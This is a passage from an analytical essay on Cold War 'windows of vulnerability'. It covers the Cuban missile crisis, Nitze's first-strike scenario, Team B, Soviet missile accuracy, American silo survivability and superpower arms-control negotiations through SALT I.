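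The Soviet Union's window of vulnerability passes the capability check, since the American lead was large and already existed. It is less clear whether that lead would have decided a war. An American first strike might have destroyed most Soviet ICBMs, but the Soviet Union also had bombers and submarine-launched missiles that could reach the United States, and its hundreds of shorter-range missiles could have devastated Western Europe. Gilpatric also did not threaten to attack first. But Soviet planners had no more reason to trust American restraint than the Gaither panel had to trust Soviet restraint, and they could expect the United States to press harder in a crisis.

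### Why put missiles in Cuba?

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping missiles to Cuba. It planned to install 40 launchers there, 24 for medium-range missiles and 16 for intermediate-range ones. By Parkinson and Potter's count, the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers on its own territory that summer, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based launchers that could reach the United States. The plan used types of missile that Soviet industry could already produce, and it was probably the fastest way to narrow the gap.

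Khrushchev also had reason to fear for Cuba. The United States had sponsored the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961 and was still trying to bring down Fidel Castro's government. In an estimate of 19 September 1962, quoted by Alpha History, American intelligence agencies judged that the main purpose of the Soviet build-up on the island was to protect Castro. The estimate is weak evidence of why Khrushchev sent the missiles, though, because the agencies thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to send any.

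American participants are not reliable guides to Soviet motives either. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) argues that the familiar story of the crisis came from the Kennedy administration and its members' memoirs, and that much of it is misleading. Gilpatric told WGBH that he had not considered the missiles a major strategic move, but thought they would complicate American policy on Berlin and NATO. He was describing their effect on the United States, which already had a far larger arsenal, and they could have mattered much more to the Soviet Union.

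Khrushchev gave both motives in his memoirs and put the defence of Cuba first. He had an interest in putting it first. He had withdrawn the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade, so he could claim success only if protecting Cuba had been the aim.

The missile balance explains Khrushchev's choice of weapons better than the defense of Cuba does. Soviet troops, or short-range nuclear weapons that could destroy an invasion fleet, would have been enough to deter a landing. The Soviet Union sent both, so it did not need missiles that could reach most of the United States for that purpose. The secrecy is also hard to explain if Khrushchev only wanted to deter an invasion, since a deterrent works only when the other side knows about it. It makes more sense as an attempt to change the balance before the United States could react, as Debs and Monteiro would expect of a state that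 can hide its weapons until they are ready. But both motives probably mattered, because without the threat to Castro, Khrushchev would have had less reason to act and Castro would have had less reason to accept the missiles.

According to History News Network, the historian John Lewis Gaddis suggested that Kennedy's posturing during and after the 1960 election may have led to the Cuban missile crisis. The connection is plausible but indirect. Kennedy's charges helped to justify an American build-up, and Gilpatric's speech then exposed the Soviet Union's weakness, but Khrushchev chose a response that brought the superpowers close to war. After he withdrew the missiles, American intelligence agencies judged in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) that Soviet leaders were "far from willing" to accept inferiority, but were not trying to match the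 number of American weapons. The long Soviet build-up of ICBMs showed that the agencies were right about the first point.

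## Was the 1970s window of vulnerability real?

The Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States by the early 1970s, but at first this did little to threaten the American missile force. Nearly every Soviet ICBM carried a single warhead, and an attacker with such missiles needs at least one for every silo it destroys. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, as the United States had already done. The largest, which NATO called the SS-18, eventually carried ten. With 210 SS-18s, the Soviet Union could in principle aim two warheads at every American silo and still have almost 1,200 other ICBMs left.

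Many American analysts concluded that a dangerous period would begin in the early 1980s, when they expected Soviet warheads to be accurate enough for such an attack. It would last until the United States had new missiles later in the decade.

### Nitze's argument

Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, made the best-known case for alarm. In January 1976 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the Soviet Union was moving towards being able to win a nuclear war. The chapter *The Nitze Scenario* in *America's Cold Warrior* describes the sequence of events he feared.

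1. The Soviet Union evacuates or shelters the people in its cities, then fires part of its ICBM force at American silos while trying to spare American cities.
2. The United States loses most of its ICBMs, the weapons best suited to attacking Soviet silos.
3. The president still has submarines and bombers, and can use them to destroy Soviet cities.
4. If he does, the Soviet Union destroys American cities with the missiles it has held back.
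5. The president can see this coming, so he surrenders.

Nitze thought this was extremely unlikely. He worried that Soviet leaders would know how such a war would end and would take more risks around the world, confident that an American president would back down in a crisis as Khrushchev had in 1962. His argument was mainly about coercion, so showing that Soviet leaders would never launch the attack does not fully answer it.

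Paul Nitze measured the danger by comparing what each side would have left after the first exchange, especially its throw-weight, the total weight of warheads and equipment its missiles could carry. In July 1976 he told Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Other advisers at the meeting, including Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, objected that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting.

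Vance became Carter's Secretary of State and Brown his Secretary of Defense, while Nitze got no post. Nitze campaigned from outside the government through the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group that took its name from one founded in 1950 to support rearmament. The new committee wanted higher defence spending and opposed the SALT II arms treaty. In August 1977, after meeting Nitze and other members, Carter complained in his diary that they had insinuated the country was "on the verge of catastrophe".

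Brown told Carter privately that Nitze saw an important difference between a war that killed 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans and one with those numbers reversed. Brown disagreed, partly because nobody could estimate the deaths that precisely and partly because either outcome would be a catastrophe. In 1978, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, called the vulnerability of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, "unpleasantly real", but thought Nitze's scenarios were "highly implausible".

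### Team B

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let a group of outside experts, which became known as Team B, write a rival estimate using the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. Nitze belonged to the group, and Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, wrote its final report.

According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the organisers deliberately chose critics who already believed that Soviet military policy was more threatening than most people recognised. They wanted to see whether the evidence could reasonably support that view. This is a sensible way to test an estimate, but it cannot show which view is more likely to be right.

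Team B's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976) offered what it called an alternative view of Soviet strategic objectives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which defends the exercise, credits Team B with exposing several bad habits among intelligence analysts, such as assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans (mirror-imaging) and examining each Soviet weapon in isolation.

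The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* was more critical. The committee accepted that outside reviews were legitimate and some of the technical criticisms were valid. But it found that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion, and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to the current one. The committee also regretted that details had leaked to the press in garbled and one-sided form.

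Team B nevertheless influenced the official view. In the estimates that followed, analysts wrote that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". They also revised their figures for the accuracy of Soviet missiles, on which the threat to American silos depended.

### From accuracy to surviving silos

The greatest distance at which a warhead destroys a silo is its lethal radius, which depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. If misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

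kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the silo has an even chance of surviving, because half of all warheads land within the CEP. When the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the silo's chance falls to one in sixteen.

Suppose the lethal radius is 300 metres. A warhead with a CEP of 250 metres then has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo, while one with a CEP of 400 metres has a 32 per cent chance. If the attacker fires two warheads at each of 1,000 silos and nothing malfunctions, about 136 silos survive in the first case and 458 in the second. Misjudging the accuracy of Soviet missiles by 150 metres could therefore change the estimated number of American missiles left to retaliate by more than a factor of three.

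American analysts made errors at least this large. In 1974 they thought the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads had a CEP no better than about 470 metres. They expected the next generation, due in the early 1980s, to reach 280 metres. On these figures, the Soviet Union probably could not threaten most American silos until the middle or late 1980s. After Team B they lowered the estimate for the existing missiles to about 400 metres, which by itself changed little.

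The larger change came in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its three main missiles. American analysts apparently took these for the new generation they had not expected for several years, and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. By the 1981 estimate, they gave two Soviet warheads a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s.

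### What the Soviet tests showed

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, checked these figures against Soviet documents in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. He relied mainly on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Soviet planners put the CEP of the improved missiles at 350 to 400 metres, and one of the three showed a CEP of about 400 metres in a series of flight tests. The original versions were less accurate, with a CEP of 650 to 700 metres.

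The table applies the formula to both countries' figures. It keeps the lethal radius at 300 metres throughout, although the warheads differed in power, and assumes that every missile works.

| CEP | Source of the figure | One warhead | Two warheads | Silos left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet, first SS-18s | 12% | 22% | 780 |
| 470 m | American (1974), first missiles | 25% | 43% | 570 |
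| 400 m | American (after 1976), first missiles; Soviet, improved missiles | 32% | 54% | 460 |
| 350 m | Soviet, improved missiles at their best | 40% | 64% | 360 |
| 280 m | American, improved missiles | 55% | 80% | 200 |
| 220 m | American, improved missiles at their best; Soviet, missiles deployed in 1988 | 72% | 92% | 80 |

American analysts had overrated the first Soviet missiles even before Team B, and the 1976 revision increased their error. They were also wrong about the timing. The Soviet Union did build missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, but it only decided to develop them in 1983 and deployed them in 1988. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American analysts had reported a decade earlier.

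The Pentagon claimed in a 1981 booklet on the Soviet threat that one warhead from a ten-warhead SS-18 had "a better than fifty percent chance" of destroying a Minuteman silo (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*, 1981). Using the Soviet accuracy figure of 370 metres for that missile, the formula gives a chance of about 37 per cent.

Americans also overrated the strength of Soviet silos, which made the balance after a first exchange look worse. Western estimates of the silos' resistance to blast ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch. In 1979 the strongest Soviet silos could withstand 1,500, and about 40 per cent of silos could withstand no more than 150. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have been available to retaliate after an American first strike that year, roughly 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence thought.

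### How strong is Podvig's case?

Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability "did not exist" and that the Soviet Union never had the capability to destroy most of the Minuteman force. The second claim is too strong. If the Soviet force of 1991 matched what American analysts had described in 1981, it could have destroyed about three-quarters of the silos. Even with the accuracy of the early 1980s, Soviet missiles could have destroyed roughly half of them in the illustration above. The Soviet threat to American silos was therefore serious, but it was much smaller than Nitze believed and grew more slowly.

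The data have limits too. Much of the evidence comes from one official's papers. Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error of their missiles, which Podvig converted to CEP by dividing by 2.3. The tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, but a missile fired at an American silo would have flown 8,000 or 9,000. Missiles usually become less accurate over longer distances, so Soviet missiles may have been less accurate against silos than they were in the tests. On the other hand, Podvig acknowledges that simple models like his tend to underestimate what an attacker can do. When he put the American assumptions about accuracy and warhead power into his model, it gave the same results as the official estimates, so the disagreement seems to come from the data, not the model.

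The National Institute for Public Policy's defence of Team B concerns how analysts should reason about an adversary, so it does not rebut this evidence. Team B could have been right about mirror-imaging even if the estimates that followed were wrong about the missiles.

Soviet leaders' aims are harder to know. According to Podvig, they settled a fierce internal debate around 1970 by choosing forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Engineers designed the new missiles so they could launch two and a half to three minutes after an attack on their silo. The Soviet Union also protected missile electronics against radiation, built warning radars and spent heavily on mobile missiles.

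This evidence is not decisive, because a country that planned to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive. The history of the guided warhead is stronger evidence. Soviet engineers tested a warhead that could steer itself to its target, which would have made their missiles far more accurate, but the government shelved it in 1980. A government intent on destroying American silos would have had strong reason to keep developing it. Work resumed in 1984, but the Soviet Union never deployed the weapon.

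Soviet leaders could also see their own test results, so they knew they lacked the accuracy Americans feared and had no reason to feel emboldened by it. They could still have exploited American fears, as Khrushchev had, but Brezhnev's government denied seeking such a capability. Few people in Washington believed the denials, as the bargaining model would predict.

### Why the fear was reasonable

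American analysts could count Soviet missile silos from satellite photographs, so their figures for the size of the force were good. But they had to infer the missiles' accuracy, because they had no comparable way to measure how far a warhead had landed from its target on a Soviet test range.

They had even less evidence about Soviet strategy. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* pointed out that hawks and doves could each produce many quotations and statistics to support opposite conclusions. Soviet leaders kept their nuclear strategy secret, and may never have worked out a coherent one.

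The Soviet build-up was beyond dispute. By 1983 the Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 ICBMs with more than 5,000 warheads, while the United States had 1,047 with about 2,150. The Soviet force had about four times the throw-weight. In the late 1970s it was reasonable to expect this growth to continue, although American forecasts were sometimes far too high. In 1974 the highest was 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Podvig found that Soviet planners were aiming for 6,200 to 6,500 and intended to stop there. The forecasts of the late 1970s were better, with a low end of 6,500.

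### Submarines, bombers and the Scowcroft Commission

People at the time could challenge Nitze's conclusion without any Soviet documents. Even if the Soviet Union had destroyed every American silo, it would still have faced American submarines and bombers. In 1979 Nitze estimated that a Soviet attack would destroy 90 per cent of American ICBMs, half of the bombers and 35 per cent of the submarine-launched missiles. American submarines carried about 5,000 warheads in the early 1980s, so more than 3,000 would have survived at the loss rate he estimated.

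The intelligence agencies agreed. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, introduces a collection of declassified documents that includes a CIA study from about 1981. The CIA accepted that Soviet ICBMs had the "theoretical potential" to destroy most of the warheads on American land-based missiles, but concluded that the United States could still retaliate massively. It expected Soviet civil defences to protect leaders and essential workers, but not the general population or the economy. That undermines the first step of Nitze's scenario, in which the Soviet Union shelters its people before attacking.

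Nitze knew the submarines would survive, but argued that a president would not dare to use them against cities. Soviet leaders would have had to stake their country's survival on that restraint, and they could not have relied on it. Fallout from two thousand nuclear explosions in the American interior would probably have killed millions of people, and a president might not have treated this as a limited attack. He could also have struck military bases, ports and airfields without targeting cities.

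An attack on the whole American force would also have been hard to time. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, long before ICBMs from the Soviet Union could reach the American silos. If the Soviets launched both at once, the United States would have time to fire its ICBMs after the bases were hit. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off.

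In January 1983 President Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to decide what to do about American ICBMs. James Woolsey, who had defended Nitze at the 1976 meeting with Carter, was a member, and Harold Brown was a senior counsellor. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) reported in April that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all American silos with only part of its ICBM force. But it treated the silos' vulnerability as only part of the problem, because the United States had several kinds of forces, which made an attack much harder to plan. According to Podvig, the commission judged a disarming attack virtually impossible, and this finally settled the issue.

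If the Soviet data are right, the commission was wrong about the silos, but its conclusion did not depend on its view of them. The window fails the consequence check even on the American figures for accuracy, at least with respect to war.

The commission was less reassuring about coercion. It thought that if the Soviet Union could destroy American military targets and the United States could not do the same in return, Soviet leaders might feel able to threaten or even start a conventional or limited nuclear war in a crisis. It also noted that Soviet leaders had not historically taken large risks.

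Events in the predicted window give little support to this fear. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which Nitze saw as proof that American weakness had emboldened Moscow. But it had also sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the United States was well ahead. In 1981, when the window was supposed to be open, Soviet leaders chose not to invade Poland despite a mass movement against its communist government. They also never tried to make the United States back down in a crisis the way it had made them back down over Cuba in 1962.

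### How the balance looked from Moscow

In the early 1990s a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers. Burr and Savranskaya published the resulting study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Its main finding was that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the Soviet leadership feared nuclear war.

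A Soviet Defence Ministry study found in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. One general recalled that at an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 per cent of their industry. When Brezhnev was supposed to press a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. This evidence contradicts Pipes's argument in the late 1970s that Soviet leaders thought the better-prepared country could win and survive a nuclear war.

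Nearly all of those interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Their reason was the same weakness that frightened Nitze. American silos looked poorly protected and stood close together, so Soviet commanders concluded that the missiles in them must be meant for use before an attack arrived.

The Soviet Union still looks dangerous in the interviews. Its leaders wanted more ICBMs than the United States because they believed the Americans were trying to stay ahead. They also kept the option of a pre-emptive strike until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The study criticised American officials for playing down this danger, since American moves in a crisis could have provoked a Soviet strike.

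Former officials had reasons to describe their work as defensive, and they were recalling events from years before. Some officers also blamed the arms industry for much of the build-up, saying it had produced weapons they did not want. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded by this. But the interviews and Podvig's documents both indicate that Soviet leaders wanted to deter an attack, so the window also fails the intention check.

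Soviet fears grew in the early 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the Reagan administration was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack. Moscow told its officers in Western capitals to watch for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. It was especially worried about the Pershing II, an accurate American missile due to arrive in West Germany in late 1983 that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

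Much of what is known about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. But Soviet intelligence was searching for signs of an American attack during the years when Nitze expected Soviet leaders to feel most confident.

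The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have argued that Soviet leaders were responding to a real American advantage and doubted that their own second-strike force was secure. Green later wrote *The Revolution that Failed*, which, according to H-Diplo, is about why the superpowers kept racing in the 1970s if both already had enough weapons to deter an attack. If each side feared that the other could find and destroy its weapons, racing made more sense than the usual theory of deterrence suggests.

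Several facts support their view. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and the United States was better at hunting them. The Soviet Union also relied on silos, which left it exposed to new American missiles. But the roughly 300 Soviet ICBMs that could have survived an American attack in 1979 were enough to devastate the United States. The Soviet Union had better grounds for feeling vulnerable than the United States did, but the American advantage was not large enough to make an attack safe.

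### What the belief changed

Nitze's scenario affected American policy even under Carter, who never answered the letter Nitze sent him in March 1977. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his staff worked on plans for limited nuclear attacks, so that a president would have choices other than surrendering or destroying cities. They also tried to ensure that the president could still command his forces during a nuclear war.

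Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 but continued to develop the MX missile, which would carry ten warheads. In 1979 he approved a plan to move 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack. Nitze had proposed a similar system in 1976. Carter's plan would have addressed the weakness Nitze and others had identified, but it was expensive and unpopular with people who lived nearby.

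In October 1981 Reagan dropped the shelter plan and announced that the first MX missiles would go into existing silos. He also revived the B-1 bomber and approved the Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to destroy silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that Reagan chose silos for the MX just as the Pentagon was warning that Soviet missiles could destroy them. If the window was real, the new missiles would be as vulnerable as the old ones.

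In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission also recommended putting 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, a proposal that Reagan endorsed, according to the State Department. According to an article from that year held by the Belfer Center, the commission mainly sought a political compromise on the MX, whereas earlier panels had sought a technical solution. The commission also wanted a small mobile missile, nicknamed Midgetman, to make the land-based force less vulnerable, but the United States never deployed it. Zwart (2012) attributes the shrinking of the MX programme, from 200 missiles in protected bases to 50 in vulnerable silos, to rivalry between the armed services, competition for money, arms control and a long struggle with Congress.

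By then the government had other arguments for the missile, which did not depend on closing a window of vulnerability. In the White House's *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile*, Reagan said that cancelling the missile would signal a lack of resolve and weaken the American position in arms talks.

American defence spending rose from about $134 billion in 1980 to about $253 billion in 1985, roughly a third after inflation. Fear of the window was only one cause. The invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran had also made voters and Congress more willing to pay for arms, and most of the money went to conventional forces. In 1978 Nitze himself put annual spending on strategic weapons at only about $10 billion. Fear of the window had more influence on which nuclear weapons the United States bought than on total spending, since it strengthened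 the case for missiles that could destroy Soviet silos.

It also affected ideas about nuclear war. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, links Team B to the American move away from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both are certain to be destroyed. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences. Podvig lists it, the MX and the Trident II among the results of the debate over vulnerability.

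The first MX missiles entered service in 1986 and the Trident II in 1990. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the United States meanwhile used the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks to shift the nuclear balance further in its favour, and the 1991 treaty reflected American ideas about stability more than Soviet ones.

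## Did closing windows prevent arms control?

The bargaining theory predicts that the leading side will want an arms freeze and the side catching up will refuse it. A closing window could therefore block an agreement, or lead the stronger side to seek one while it still has a lead to keep. Rivals may also be able to agree once they are roughly equal, because neither then expects to gain much by waiting. The superpowers' negotiations between 1946 and 1987 offer some support for each idea.

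### The Baruch Plan

American officials knew that their atomic monopoly would be short. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research for the government, had predicted in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international agency to control atomic energy and inspect every country. Under his plan, no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

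The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should move first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each following a further step towards international control. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb before negotiating about anything else. Under the American plan, inspectors would have entered the Soviet Union while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret.

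Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in October that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate to the Commission, objected mainly to losing the veto, which he said would violate the UN Charter. The Commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

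Stalin's cables, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that inspection was not the main obstacle to arms control. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies. He gave up little by doing so, because the bodies would have come under the Security Council, where he had a veto. He had already started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up the project, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either.

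The theory predicts that a country expecting to catch up will refuse such an offer, as the Soviet Union did. It is harder to say whether Baruch's offer was an attempt to lock in a lead, since the United States would eventually have had to disarm. But American military planners had little faith in the inspections the plan depended on. A paper published by the State Department recommended that the Joint Chiefs agree that no realistic inspection system was yet apparent.

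### The test-ban talks

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, when it had just finished an intensive series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. This timing makes the offer less surprising from a country that was behind in the arms race and so should have had little interest in a freeze.

The strongest resistance came from officials in the United States, which was ahead. According to the State Department's summary of the records, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission argued that a halt to testing would stop work on smaller weapons with less fallout. They said nobody could be sure the Soviet Union had stopped testing, and that both countries would build more weapons to make up for the lost improvements. These officials cared more about continuing to improve American weapons than about stopping Soviet progress.

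John Foster Dulles had opposed concessions in January because he thought they would look weak. By the spring he feared that without a radical step the United States would become "a militaristic nation in world opinion without friends and allies". In August the administration decided to offer to suspend tests for three years, and for longer only if the two sides made satisfactory progress on an inspection system. Britain did not want to stop testing until it had developed its own weapons, so Congress changed the law to let the United States share more nuclear information with it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn without a treaty.

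The talks then ran into a technical problem. Experts meeting in Geneva had thought that a network of monitoring stations could detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more with 80 to 90 per cent confidence, but new American tests showed that the network could do so only above 20 kilotons. John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban only tests in the atmosphere. Eisenhower still wanted to ban all tests, but the Soviet delegates would not accept the new data and insisted on a veto over inspections.

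In January 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, suggested banning only explosions large enough to detect reliably. In March the Soviet Union agreed to discuss this if both sides also stopped smaller tests, without inspection. The United States would do so only for a fixed period, while scientists from both countries worked on better detection. The two positions were close, but the U-2 incident in May soured relations. By November the Soviet Union seemed to be waiting for a better offer from Kennedy. It resumed testing in September 1961.

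The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without sending inspectors. It also let the United States keep an advantage. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

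The Soviet Union accepted those terms although it was well behind in underground testing. Cameron argues that both superpowers wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would be much harder for it to develop without atmospheric tests. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev also wanted a less confrontational policy. Preventing a German bomb apparently mattered more to him than catching up. France and China, which had further to go in developing their own weapons, refused to sign.

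### Advice to wait for a stable balance

The State and Defense Departments had meanwhile commissioned Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, to study disarmament before a ten-nation conference due to open in March 1960. His group gave the plainest argument of the period for letting a window of vulnerability delay arms control. It expected the American position in the early 1960s to be weaker than at any time since the Second World War, because the Soviet Union might soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most of SAC. It thought Soviet negotiators treated agreements as confirming existing facts, so a weaker United States would get worse terms. It advised against limiting strategic forces until there was a stable balance of deterrence.

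The group thought the balance could be stable even if one side had more missiles. If an attacker needed three missiles to destroy one of the defender's, an attacker with 1,800 missiles could destroy only 600 of the defender's 1,000, and the remaining 400 could do frightful damage in return. Once both sides had forces this hard to destroy, neither would gain much by building more, and treaties could help to limit numbers or slow the testing of better missiles. The group warned that deep cuts would need stricter inspection, because a few hidden missiles matter more when the other side has few of its own.

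The Defense Department did not share the group's alarm. In *Letter From Gates to Herter*, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told the Secretary of State that American strategic forces were "substantially in excess" of Soviet ones. An attached note mentioned plans for a further memorandum saying that the department disagreed with the study's judgements. Eisenhower hoped to discuss a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, although Coolidge's group had advised against negotiating one yet. The Soviet delegation walked out of the conference in June 1960.

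The study therefore shows how fear of a window could have prevented a deal, but not that it did. The group relied on a missile gap that did not exist. A freeze on strategic forces in early 1960 would have left the United States with a large lead in bombers and the Soviet Union with a handful of ICBMs. If the United States had followed the advice, it would have turned down a deal that favoured it.

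### Inspection and its dangers

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers an explanation that does not depend on who is ahead. Fearon asked why states go to war when a settlement would spare both sides the fighting. Coe and Vaynman ask the same question about arms races, which cost both sides money that an agreement could save. A government could remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, so that fear does not fully explain why states fail to agree. But inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also find targets and weaknesses. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also make the inspected country much easier to attack, no agreement is possible.

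Their model gives a condition for an agreement that each side monitors only with its own spies and satellites. Let S be what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let G be what a cheating state gains by completing its weapon, compared with being caught, and k the cost of trying. In each period a secret attempt succeeds with probability λ, and the other side detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. With δ as the discount factor, the agreement can hold if

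δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the state's expected gain from cheating, and the left side is the largest expected loss its rival can impose. Suppose S is 2, G is 5, k is 0.1, λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The chance of detection must then be at least 10 per cent per period. If the finished weapon would shift more power, so that G is 8, the chance must be at least 27 per cent. A larger potential shift in power therefore requires better monitoring. If satellites cannot provide it, the two states need inspectors, and one or both may find them too dangerous to admit.

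American officials had recognised the problem by 1951. A CIA report that year noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It therefore recommended limiting inspections.

### From the 1964 freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors to check. The United States had several times as many ICBMs at the time, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two governments signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which froze the number of missile launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the two sides' ability to agree in 1972 when they had not in 1964.

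Better satellites only partly explain why an agreement was possible in 1972 but not in 1964. American satellites had been good enough to end the missile-gap controversy in 1961, three years before the freeze proposal failed. The Soviet Union had also caught up between 1964 and 1972, so a freeze would no longer have kept it in an inferior position. Because better satellites and rough parity arrived together, comparing the two years cannot separate their effects. Satellites do explain why the agreement covered silos and submarines, which they could count, but not the warheads inside each missile, which they could not.

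By then the United States had its own reason to want a freeze. The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and Congress was reluctant to pay for new American ones. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited the United States to just over 1,050 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union to about 1,600 for five years. It did not limit warheads, and the United States had many more of them.

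The positions were reversed in missile defence, where the Soviet Union feared American technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) traces how the Pentagon's demands changed. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, first wanted a treaty that allowed all twelve planned sites of Safeguard, an American missile defence system. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first part of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and his deputy concluded that Congress would not fund all twelve sites soon, and began to favour limiting the Soviet Union to the low number that Congress would fund. The United States proposed low equal limits in April 1970, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted them in principle.

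Laird regretted the offer when Congress seemed willing to pay for more anti-ballistic missile (ABM) sites. In 1971 American negotiators asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, then for two to one. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equality. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites.

American officials supported the treaty for opposite reasons. The State Department and the arms control agency thought missile defences were dangerous and wanted to limit them permanently. Laird's side wanted to hold back Soviet defences until American technology improved and Congress would spend more. It insisted on the right to continue research and to withdraw from the treaty. Officials who expected the United States to pull ahead could accept limits because they did not expect the limits to last.

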